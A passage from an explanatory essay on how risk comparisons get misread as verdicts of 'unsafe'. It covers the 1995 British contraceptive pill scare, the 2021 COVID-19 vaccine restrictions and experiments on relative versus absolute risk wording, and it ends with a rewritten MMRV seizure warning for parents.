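Barnett and Breakwell call the effect on pregnancies "unproveable". That seems too strong for the claim that the warning led to more conceptions, since a sudden rise in one autumn but not in the next two is hard to explain otherwise. It is fair for the claim that women became pregnant because they took "riskier" to mean "unsafe", because nobody recorded what each woman concluded before she stopped taking her tablets. Some may have understood the comparison and decided not to take another tablet of the riskier kind until they could reach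 a doctor.

There are some signs of the misreading, though. A speaker in The Independent's *Health* described women as reasoning that "yesterday, the experts thought that those brands were safe and today they don't", and wondering which brands would be next. Barnett and Breakwell report a survey in which the share of women who would never consider the pill rose from 24% in 1993 to 33% in 1996. Schering, a maker of the newer pills, commissioned the survey. The rise in women rejecting the pill altogether is striking because the comparison favored the older pills, and the committee had taken the three studies as reassurance about them.

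### The dispute over the comparison itself

Taking "less safe" to mean "unsafe" is a misreading of a true ranking, but experts disagreed for years about whether the older pills were safer. Walter Spitzer, who had worked on one of the three studies, flew to London within days and accused the committee of misinterpreting that study. The manufacturers made similar arguments in letters to doctors.

Farmer, Williams and colleagues at the University of Surrey tested the ranking in *Effect of 1995 pill scare on rates of venous thromboembolism among women* (2000). If the newer pills doubled the risk, the mass switch to older ones should have reduced the number of clots. The team examined records from 304 general practices for 1993 to 1998. The newer pills' share of use fell from 53% before the warning to 14% afterward, but the rate of clots among pill users did not fall. The ratio of the later rate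 to the earlier one, adjusted for age, was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.39). The team counted 97 clots after the warning, while a doubled risk would have predicted about 69.

If the newer pills carry twice the risk of the older ones, the average risk is 1.53 times that of the older pills when 53.4% of users take the newer ones, and 1.14 times when 14% do. The rate should then have fallen to 0.74 of its earlier level, just outside Farmer and colleagues' interval. If the newer pills carry 1.7 times the risk, the rate should have fallen to 0.80, just inside the interval. The study is therefore evidence against a doubling but can't exclude a smaller increase, such as the 1.7 times that the British regulator had adopted as its estimate in 1999.

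A second team, Jick and colleagues, used the same database and reached a different conclusion. MDedge's *What is the risk of venous thromboembolism (VTE) among women taking third-generation* reports that women on the newer pills had 1.9 times the clot risk (1.3 to 2.8) of women on older pills containing levonorgestrel, with 3.8 clots per 10,000 woman-years against 2.2. The team also found that the overall rate had not fallen after the warning.

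Comparing women on the two pills in the same years is a more direct test than comparing an earlier period with a later one, because other changes over time can hide the effect. For instance, doctors may have become better at spotting clots. Farmer and colleagues replied that the count would then have jumped right after the announcement, which it didn't. But this argument works only against a sudden improvement. A gradual one could have canceled out a real benefit, and in 2014 the regulator attributed some of the long-term increase to better diagnosis.

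Kemmeren, Algra and Grobbee (2001), in *Third generation oral contraceptives and risk of venous thrombosis*, pooled seven studies and found that the newer pills carried 1.7 times the risk of the older ones (1.4 to 2.0). Funding seemed to matter, since the figure was 1.3 in studies paid for by drug companies and 2.3 in the others. Organon, Schering and Wyeth, which sold the newer pills, also supported Farmer and colleagues' department but had no control over its research.

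Del Bono and colleagues write that Farmer's results "disproved" the studies behind the warning. This goes too far, since later evidence mostly supports the ranking. The regulator's 2014 review put the newer pills' risk at 1.5 to 2 times that of levonorgestrel pills. A Danish study of 1.4 million women, described in Medical Brief's *Some hormonal contraceptives linked to clots* (2025), compared pill users with women who used no hormones. Users of pills with third-generation hormones had 14.2 extra clots per 10,000 woman-years (9.2 to 19.3), and users of low-estrogen pills with levonorgestrel had 3.0 (−1.8 to 7.7).

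Meanwhile, women who had had clots sued the three manufacturers. CMS Law-Now's *XYZ & Others v Schering Healthcare, Organon and Wyeth* (2002) explains that the High Court in London had to decide whether the newer pills more than doubled the risk of clots compared with the older ones. If a pill multiplies the risk by R, the share of clots among its users that they would have avoided on the other pill is (R − 1) ÷ R. That share is 41% at a relative risk of 1.7 and half at 2. Doubling was the threshold because, above 2, each woman can say that she would probably not have had a clot on the older pill.

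The judge preferred an analysis that showed no difference in risk, and would otherwise have settled on a relative risk of 1.7. The women would have lost either way, because the court's test for causation required a relative risk above 2. That test depended on the ratio between the risks, not on how much risk is acceptable. A pill that raised the risk from one in a million to three in a million would have passed, while one that raised it from 10% to 17% would have failed.

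### Harm from the warning, and benefit from switching

A woman who switched from a newer pill to an older one without a gap in contraception had understood the comparison correctly. If the ranking is right, she reduced her risk of a clot and gave up little. Kemmeren and colleagues estimated that switching would mean 1.5 fewer clots per 10,000 women and four fewer deaths per million women each year.

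If a hypothetical million women switched for a year, that would prevent about 150 clots. If pregnancy leads to a clot in 12 of every 20,000 women, the statistics office's 30,000 extra conceptions would have caused about 18. On clots alone, the warning may have done more good than harm, though neither team that looked for a fall in the overall clot rate found one. The main harm was the unplanned pregnancies, largely among young women, whose risk of clots was already low.

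A similar scare in France seems to have had a better outcome. In 2012 and 2013, after heavy media coverage of the clot risk, use of third- and fourth-generation pills fell by 45%. According to Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, women switched to older pills, intrauterine devices and implants. Hospital admissions for clots in the lungs fell by 341, or 11%, among women of childbearing age, with no such trend among men of the same age or among older women. The French medicines agency thought the switch might explain the fall. Prescrire asked why it had taken a media scare to bring this about.

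The British regulator's 2014 advice contrasted with what happened in 1995. It estimated that the newer pills led to roughly 4.5 extra clots per 10,000 women a year, about three times the difference in the usual 1995 figures. Yet it told doctors that no woman needed to change her pill because of the review, and that the benefits of any combined contraceptive far outweighed the risk of serious side effects. It still ranked the pills by risk, but it stated separately that all of them were acceptable to use. MDedge's account of Jick and colleagues' results had similarly advised doctors to favor older pills for new users but not to insist that current users switch.

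### Three COVID-19 vaccines in 2021

In 2021, health authorities restricted three COVID-19 vaccines in favor of others. The first was AstraZeneca's. In March, European doctors reported a rare and dangerous combination of blood clots and low platelets in people who had recently received the vaccine, and more than a dozen countries suspended its use. By the end of the month, the British regulator had counted 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses, or about four cases per million.

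On April 7, British advisers recommended that healthy adults under 30 get a different vaccine where one was available, and a month later they raised the age to 40. Younger people had less to gain from the vaccine because COVID-19 rarely made them seriously ill. The advisers said that people who had had a first dose without this complication should get their second as planned. Germany had at first limited the vaccine to people under 65 because it lacked data on older people, but now reserved it mainly for people aged 60 and over.

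Denmark dropped AstraZeneca's vaccine altogether. Søren Brostrøm, who headed the Danish Health Authority, said Denmark would still use it in a severe outbreak if it had no other vaccines to rely on. The vaccine had become the wrong choice for Denmark at that moment, but Brostrøm did not consider it too dangerous to use.

In mid-March 2021, YouGov asked people in several countries about the AstraZeneca vaccine's absolute safety, that is, whether they thought it was safe. In Germany 55% called it unsafe and in France 61%, up from about 40% in each country in February. In Britain, which had not suspended the vaccine, 77% called it safe. Views of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines barely changed.

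YouGov asked its questions before most of the age limits existed, when people had heard about deaths and suspensions rather than about a ranking, so these answers shouldn't be attributed to a misread comparison. A suspension suggests that officials doubt a product's safety. The poll shows how quickly a large share of the public will call a vaccine unsafe, but it can't show whether a mere preference for another vaccine would have had the same effect.

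The American decision on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine also began with a ten-day pause, in April 2021, after six cases of the clotting disorder. In December, ACIP voted 15–0 to recommend the mRNA vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna over the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. By then, CDC scientists had counted 54 cases, nine fatal, after about 14 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and three cases after about 350 million doses of mRNA vaccine.

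These counts give about 3.8 cases per million doses, against fewer than 0.01 per million for mRNA vaccines, so the relative risk is around 450. The difference is still less than four cases per million doses. The ratio is large because the disorder almost never follows an mRNA vaccine, and its exact size means little because the mRNA rate rests on three cases that could all be coincidental. The extra febrile seizures after MMRV are more than 100 times as frequent as the extra clotting cases, although their relative risk is only 2. Those seizures are rarely dangerous, whereas the clotting disorder killed one patient in six.

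ACIP's members affirmed that any of the vaccines was better than none, and CDC kept Johnson & Johnson's available for people who could not or would not have an mRNA vaccine. In May 2022, FDA turned the preference for mRNA vaccines into a formal limit, restricting Johnson & Johnson's to much the same group. Neither decision treated the vaccine as worse than going unvaccinated.

Public confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was already lower well before ACIP expressed a preference. In a late April 2021 poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, 46% of American adults were confident that the vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for each of the mRNA vaccines. The 23-point gap includes people who had followed the news closely and sensibly concluded that the mRNA vaccines were safer. People who lacked confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine may also simply have been unsure. The poll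 can't show how much the pause contributed to the gap, because Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was also newer and less familiar.

The third case came closest to a pure comparison. In October 2021, Sweden, Finland, Norway, Denmark and Iceland changed their advice on Moderna's vaccine because of heart inflammation (myocarditis) in young men. Sweden paused it for people born in 1991 or later. Finland stopped giving it to men under 30, and Norway advised men of that age to choose Pfizer's instead. Iceland temporarily stopped using it entirely. All five countries had enough of Pfizer's vaccine to replace it.

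Karlstad and colleagues later published the underlying comparison in *JAMA Cardiology*, using health records for 23 million people in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Among males aged 16 to 24, the second dose led to about 6 extra cases of myocarditis per 100,000 within 28 days with Pfizer's vaccine (4 to 7) and about 18 with Moderna's (9 to 28). Moderna's extra risk was about three times Pfizer's, a difference of 13 per 100,000, or one extra case for every 7,800 young men who had Moderna's vaccine instead of Pfizer's.

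Danish officials recommended Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's for people under 18, and within a day news agencies reported that Denmark had suspended Moderna's for that age group. The Danish Health Authority then explained that there had been a misunderstanding and that Moderna's vaccine was still available.

A young Swede or Finn who got Pfizer's vaccine because of the new advice did what officials had asked and avoided a small risk while giving up almost nothing. A drop in Moderna's use among young men would therefore not be evidence of the misreading, just as the collapse in sales of the newer pills was not. To find the harm, researchers would have to count the young men who got neither vaccine but would have accepted one before the announcement, and the older people who refused Moderna's vaccine because of a finding about men in their teens and twenties.

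## Ways of stating a comparison that reduce misreading

Danish officials had to explain within a day that preferring Pfizer's vaccine for people under 18 did not mean suspending Moderna's. Hundreds of experiments on how to word risks could help officials avoid such confusion. Most of them measured how well people understood the figures, how large a difference seemed, or what people would choose. Researchers rarely asked whether people then called the riskier option unsafe, so the evidence that any wording prevents this misreading is indirect.

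### Relative and absolute figures in experiments

Cochrane's 2011 review *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* pooled 35 studies of health professionals and the public. Some studies described the same treatment benefit as a relative reduction in risk, an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat. The table gives the differences between formats in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A positive figure means the first format scored higher.

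| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

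People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but the relative figure made the benefit seem larger and the treatment more attractive. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations means about three in four people who read the relative figure were more persuaded than the average reader of the absolute one. No study in the review recorded what people did.

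People had the most trouble understanding the number needed to treat. "One extra seizure for every 2,300 toddlers" is the same kind of figure, so it probably suits officials better than parents.

The evidence on understanding is uncertain, but *Evidence-based risk communication*, a review of 84 articles, concluded that absolute reductions lead to more accurate answers. An experiment on the BBC News website shows how much a relative figure can leave out. In March 2019, the site randomly showed readers one of two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking. One version said that eating more than two portions a week lowered the chances of the condition by 50%. The other said that about 9 in 100 people who ate that much had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate less than one portion.

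*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 1,093 readers. Those who had seen only the relative figure, "50%", gave median estimates of 17 and 9 in 100 for the two risks, close to the truth. But 97% of them got the figures wrong, and the typical error for the higher risk was 11 points. Readers who had seen the two risks typically remembered them exactly, and found the story as interesting and easy to follow as the other readers did.

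The median was probably accurate because high and low guesses canceled out. The researchers warn that this might not happen with a risk of around 1 in 10,000, and the seizure risks after MMRV and MMR+V are not much higher than that. The participants had also chosen to take the survey, and four in five had a university degree.

### When the difference is a harm

Most of these experiments describe benefits, but "MMRV doubles the risk of seizures" describes a harm. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, tested a very similar sentence. In 1997, interviewers phoned 952 adults in Michigan and asked them to imagine a friend who was likely to get a crippling bone disease. When told that a daily medicine would greatly reduce her chances of getting it, 67% said they would recommend the medicine.

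Some respondents then heard that the medicine would also "double her risk of breast cancer", and the share recommending it fell by more than two-thirds. The share fell by less among others, who heard that her risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

Respondents also heard that the medicine would cut her risk of heart disease, either "by more than half" or "from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500". The harm and the benefit look evenly matched in relative terms, but in absolute terms, 10,000 women would have 30 fewer cases of heart disease and one more case of breast cancer. Twice as many people recommended the medicine when both figures were absolute as when both were relative.

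Even with absolute figures, about as many people advised against the medicine as recommended it. They may have feared cancer more than heart disease. The wording may also have hidden how much larger the benefit was than the harm, since listeners had to compare risks with denominators of 200, 500 and 10,000 over the phone. "From 50 to 20 in 10,000" and "from 1 to 2 in 10,000" would have been easier to compare, but the interviewers did not try that version.

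Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, checked 35 common recommendations against 1,119 findings. They found strong evidence for keeping denominators the same and for avoiding "1 in X" figures, relative risks and words such as "rare".

CDC's description of febrile seizures after MMRV as "rare" could lead readers to overestimate the risk. In one test of side-effect information, patients who read a verbal description estimated the chance of pancreatitis at 18% on average, while those who read a number estimated it at 2.1%.

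The word "doubles" can still sway readers when absolute figures appear beside it. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 studies of how people respond to a difference between two risks. In 14 of 17 findings, a relative figure influenced people's intentions more than the two risks or the gap between them did, whether it appeared alone or beside other statistics. A parent who reads "8.5 and 4.2 per 10,000" can see that one is about twice the other, so a writer can leave "doubles" out.

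Giving the baseline risk matters more than how the increase is expressed. In a test with 268 women, those who read the baseline risk along with the extra side-effect risk of third-generation contraceptive pills made better estimates than those who did not. Once they had the baseline, it made no difference whether the increase was relative, absolute or a number needed to harm. Even with the baseline, their estimates were much too high.

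People also worry less about a side effect when they read "10 in 100, plus 3 more" than when they read "10 in 100 against 13 in 100". Benda and colleagues rate the evidence for this as moderate. It comes from two experiments that measured concern rather than accuracy. The two versions contain the same information, so the experiments can't show which level of concern is right.

No experiment in these reviews tested whether people take "less safe" to mean "unsafe". *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* looked for studies of whether people put a difference in the right category, such as "elevated" or "below average", and found none.

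### An official warning few women understood

After the 1995 pill scare, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines withdrew its restrictions on the newer pills and published recommended wording on clot risk for patient leaflets. Berry, Raynor and colleagues (2002), in *Official warnings on thromboembolism risk with oral contraceptives fail to inform users*, then tested that wording on 186 women, including current users of the pill, past users and women who had never taken it.

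In a small test of the official wording, fewer than 12% of participants fully understood how high the risk of a clot was on the pill and in pregnancy. Fewer than 40% fully understood the relative risk, and 20% did not understand it at all. The participants had a higher education, so women in general would probably have done worse. Because the researchers tested no other wording, their results don't show what would have worked better. But a test this small could have revealed the problem before the wording reached millions of women.

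### Charts of harm and benefit by age

When British advisers restricted AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine by age in April 2021, they had charts that compared it with no vaccine. For each age group, the charts showed how many intensive care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks and how many people would have rare blood clots. *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) explains how the Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that studied how to communicate evidence, made the charts.

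The benefit depended on how much virus was circulating. These figures, from The Guardian's *How the rate of ICU admissions prevented by having the AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021), assume a low level, roughly that of Britain in March 2021.

| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented per 100,000 | Serious harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
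| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

The table uses one denominator and gives a separate result for each age group, so it does not support a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" for everyone. For people in their twenties, the harms exceeded the benefits at this level of infection. At three times that level, roughly Britain's in February, the Winton Centre's slides showed 2.2 admissions prevented in the same age group, twice the harm.

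The choice of 16 weeks also matters, because the risk comes once, at vaccination, while the benefit builds up over time. At the low level of infection, the benefit for people in their twenties would exceed the harm after about 22 weeks if infections and protection held steady. The charts also left out other hospital stays, long COVID and protection for other people. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) made similar calculations in *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*, counting hospital stays and deaths as well as intensive care.

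The Winton Centre treated the choice between vaccines as a separate question. It wrote that an equally effective vaccine without the clot risk might be preferable if it were available immediately, but that people who had to wait for it would need to weigh the risk of catching COVID-19 in the meantime. A 65-year-old could therefore conclude from the chart that AstraZeneca's vaccine was well worth having and still prefer Pfizer's.

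The centre's explanation doesn't mention testing the charts on readers. The Guardian's version used a scale that ended at 15 per 100,000, so it showed the people affected but not the many who were unaffected. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that such graphics make differences look larger than graphics that show the whole group. But with risks this low, a chart of all 100,000 people would be hard to print.

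### Informing and persuading

A speaker can mislead with accurate figures by giving the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms. "95% effective, with four extra seizures per 10,000" does this, and opponents of a vaccine can do the reverse. Cochrane's reviewers advise against giving relative figures alone because readers can't use them to weigh benefits against harms fairly. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* treats the practice as a form of non-honesty.

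Health officials may worry that being open about harms will lead fewer people to get vaccinated. In experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, Petersen, Bor and colleagues found that this does happen, but that openness also increases trust (*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, 2021). According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, long-term trust is crucial if people are to accept further doses or cooperate in the next health crisis.

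That argument assumes that trust leads to vaccination, and a later experiment casts doubt on this. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes an experiment that raised trust in science among some of its roughly 1,700 participants. Those participants were slightly less willing to be vaccinated than the others, by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was small, and trust in science is not quite the same as trust in health authorities, but the result gives officials little reason to expect openness to increase vaccination by building trust.

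*Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some advocates of openness expect it to change people's beliefs about vaccines, while others see it as a matter of public trust or an ethical duty. The ethical reason is the strongest here, because a parent choosing between MMRV and MMR+V is entitled to know about the seizure risk even if some parents then refuse both.

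Unclear messages may also do harm. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed messages they couldn't understand, and about 61% said key information was missing. People's explanations of their own doubts are weak evidence of what caused them, and the survey left out people the same messages had reassured.

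Clearer numbers will not help every reader. *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions* found that people opposed to vaccination based their choices on the possible side effects and benefits but disregarded the probabilities, even when they had looked at them. Such people may read both "4 in 10,000" and "8 in 10,000" simply as "seizures". The article cites a study in which hesitant adults were more willing to be vaccinated after experiencing the risks in an interactive simulation than after reading the same information in a table.

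### Everyday risks as benchmarks

Officials often compare a vaccine's risk with a familiar one, such as the risk of a car journey. This gives parents a sense of scale. It also addresses the threshold claim directly, because it lets parents consider whether they accept other risks of that size.

The objection to using a benchmark is that the speaker chooses it. In one experiment that Benda and colleagues describe, people rated a drug's effectiveness as more important when told their risk was above average than when told it was below average, although their actual risk was the same in both cases.

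The choice of benchmark can also change how large a vaccine's febrile seizure risk looks. After MMRV, 8.5 toddlers in 10,000 have a febrile seizure over a four-day period. That looks alarming next to the rate over four ordinary days, about 1 in 10,000, but trivial next to the 200 to 400 in 10,000 children who have had one by age five. Both benchmarks are accurate, but only the four-day one covers the same length of time as the MMRV figure.

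A car journey is a poorer benchmark because families get something from the trip and often have no safer way to make it. Parents who accept that risk can still refuse a seizure risk that a second injection would avoid. The benchmark may persuade them that MMRV isn't unsafe, but it can't show them which option to choose. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found that the evidence on putting figures in context is weaker and less complete than the evidence on denominators.

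### When a company may advertise "safer"

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription-drug advertisements* prohibits a drug company from suggesting that its drug is safer than another "in some particular" unless substantial evidence has demonstrated the difference. The rule also covers indirect suggestions, such as those made by citing comparative test data or published reports. For new drugs and for biological products such as vaccines, the FDA must have approved the claim as part of the product's labeling.

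The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* describes the kind of study that provides the main basis for substantial evidence that a new drug works. If the FDA held safety comparisons to the same standard, a company might struggle to advertise MMR+V as safer than MMRV, because the evidence on seizures comes from medical records rather than trials.

The advertising rule requires evidence for the ranking, but readers can still take a lawful "safer" to mean that the other drug is unsafe. The rule also doesn't apply to newspapers or CDC. Under a more relevant passage on trials in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), if a new drug performs similarly to an existing one, either both are effective or neither is. Researchers therefore have to explain why the drugs should count as effective, for example by citing earlier trials against placebo. A safety comparison needs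 the same kind of support before anyone can conclude from it that either drug is safe or unsafe.

### Rewriting "MMRV doubles the risk of seizures"

The sentence leaves out the kind of seizure, the dose, the child's age, the days when the risk is higher and the option that MMRV is compared with. It also gives no idea of how high the risk is or whether either option is acceptable. A fuller version for parents could read:

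Among 10,000 children aged 12 to 23 months who get their first dose as one combined shot (MMRV), about 8 or 9 have a febrile seizure 7 to 10 days later. Among 10,000 who get two separate shots at the same visit (MMR+V), about 4 do. In a four-day period with no recent vaccine, about 1 in 10,000 has one. These seizures come with a fever and are usually brief, without lasting effects. For this dose, CDC accepts both options but recommends MMR+V unless the parents prefer a single shot.

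The figure for no vaccine is an estimate from the days after MMR+V when the seizure rate had returned to its usual level. The last two sentences give a separate verdict on each option, with its source, so a reader who trusts another authority can look for that authority's view.

Experiments support some of these changes better than others:

| Change | Basis |
|---|---|
| Two risks instead of "doubles" | Strong experimental evidence that relative figures make differences seem larger |
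| One denominator throughout | Strong experimental evidence, mainly from tests of arithmetic |
| Naming the event, dose, age and days | Reasoning: the studies found the increase only under these conditions |
| Adding the figure for no vaccine | Experiments show that a baseline improves estimates; using this one as well as MMR+V is reasoning |
| A verdict on each option | Reasoning: the misreading fills in a verdict that the comparison doesn't give |

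Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues also found weaker evidence on labels that tell readers how to judge a number than on number formats. The verdicts are therefore the least tested part of the rewrite, although they address the misreading most directly.

The denominator is 10,000 partly for convenience, because out of 1,000 the risks would be 0.85 and 0.42, and parents would have to picture less than one child. Evidence is mixed on whether a larger denominator makes people worry more. In one experiment, people were less concerned about rarer side effects when they read the risks out of 100 than out of 1,000. In another, the denominator made no difference.

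A clinic could add a picture, since Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that graphics help people work out differences between risks. A square of 100 by 100 dots for each option, with 8 or 9 dots colored in one and 4 in the other, would also show the children who had no seizure.

A headline has to be much shorter. "Combined shot causes about 4 more fever seizures per 10,000 toddlers than separate shots" gives the size of the difference and the comparator, but leaves out the dose, the time window and whether each option is acceptable. An editor with space for one more sentence could add that CDC accepts either option for toddlers.
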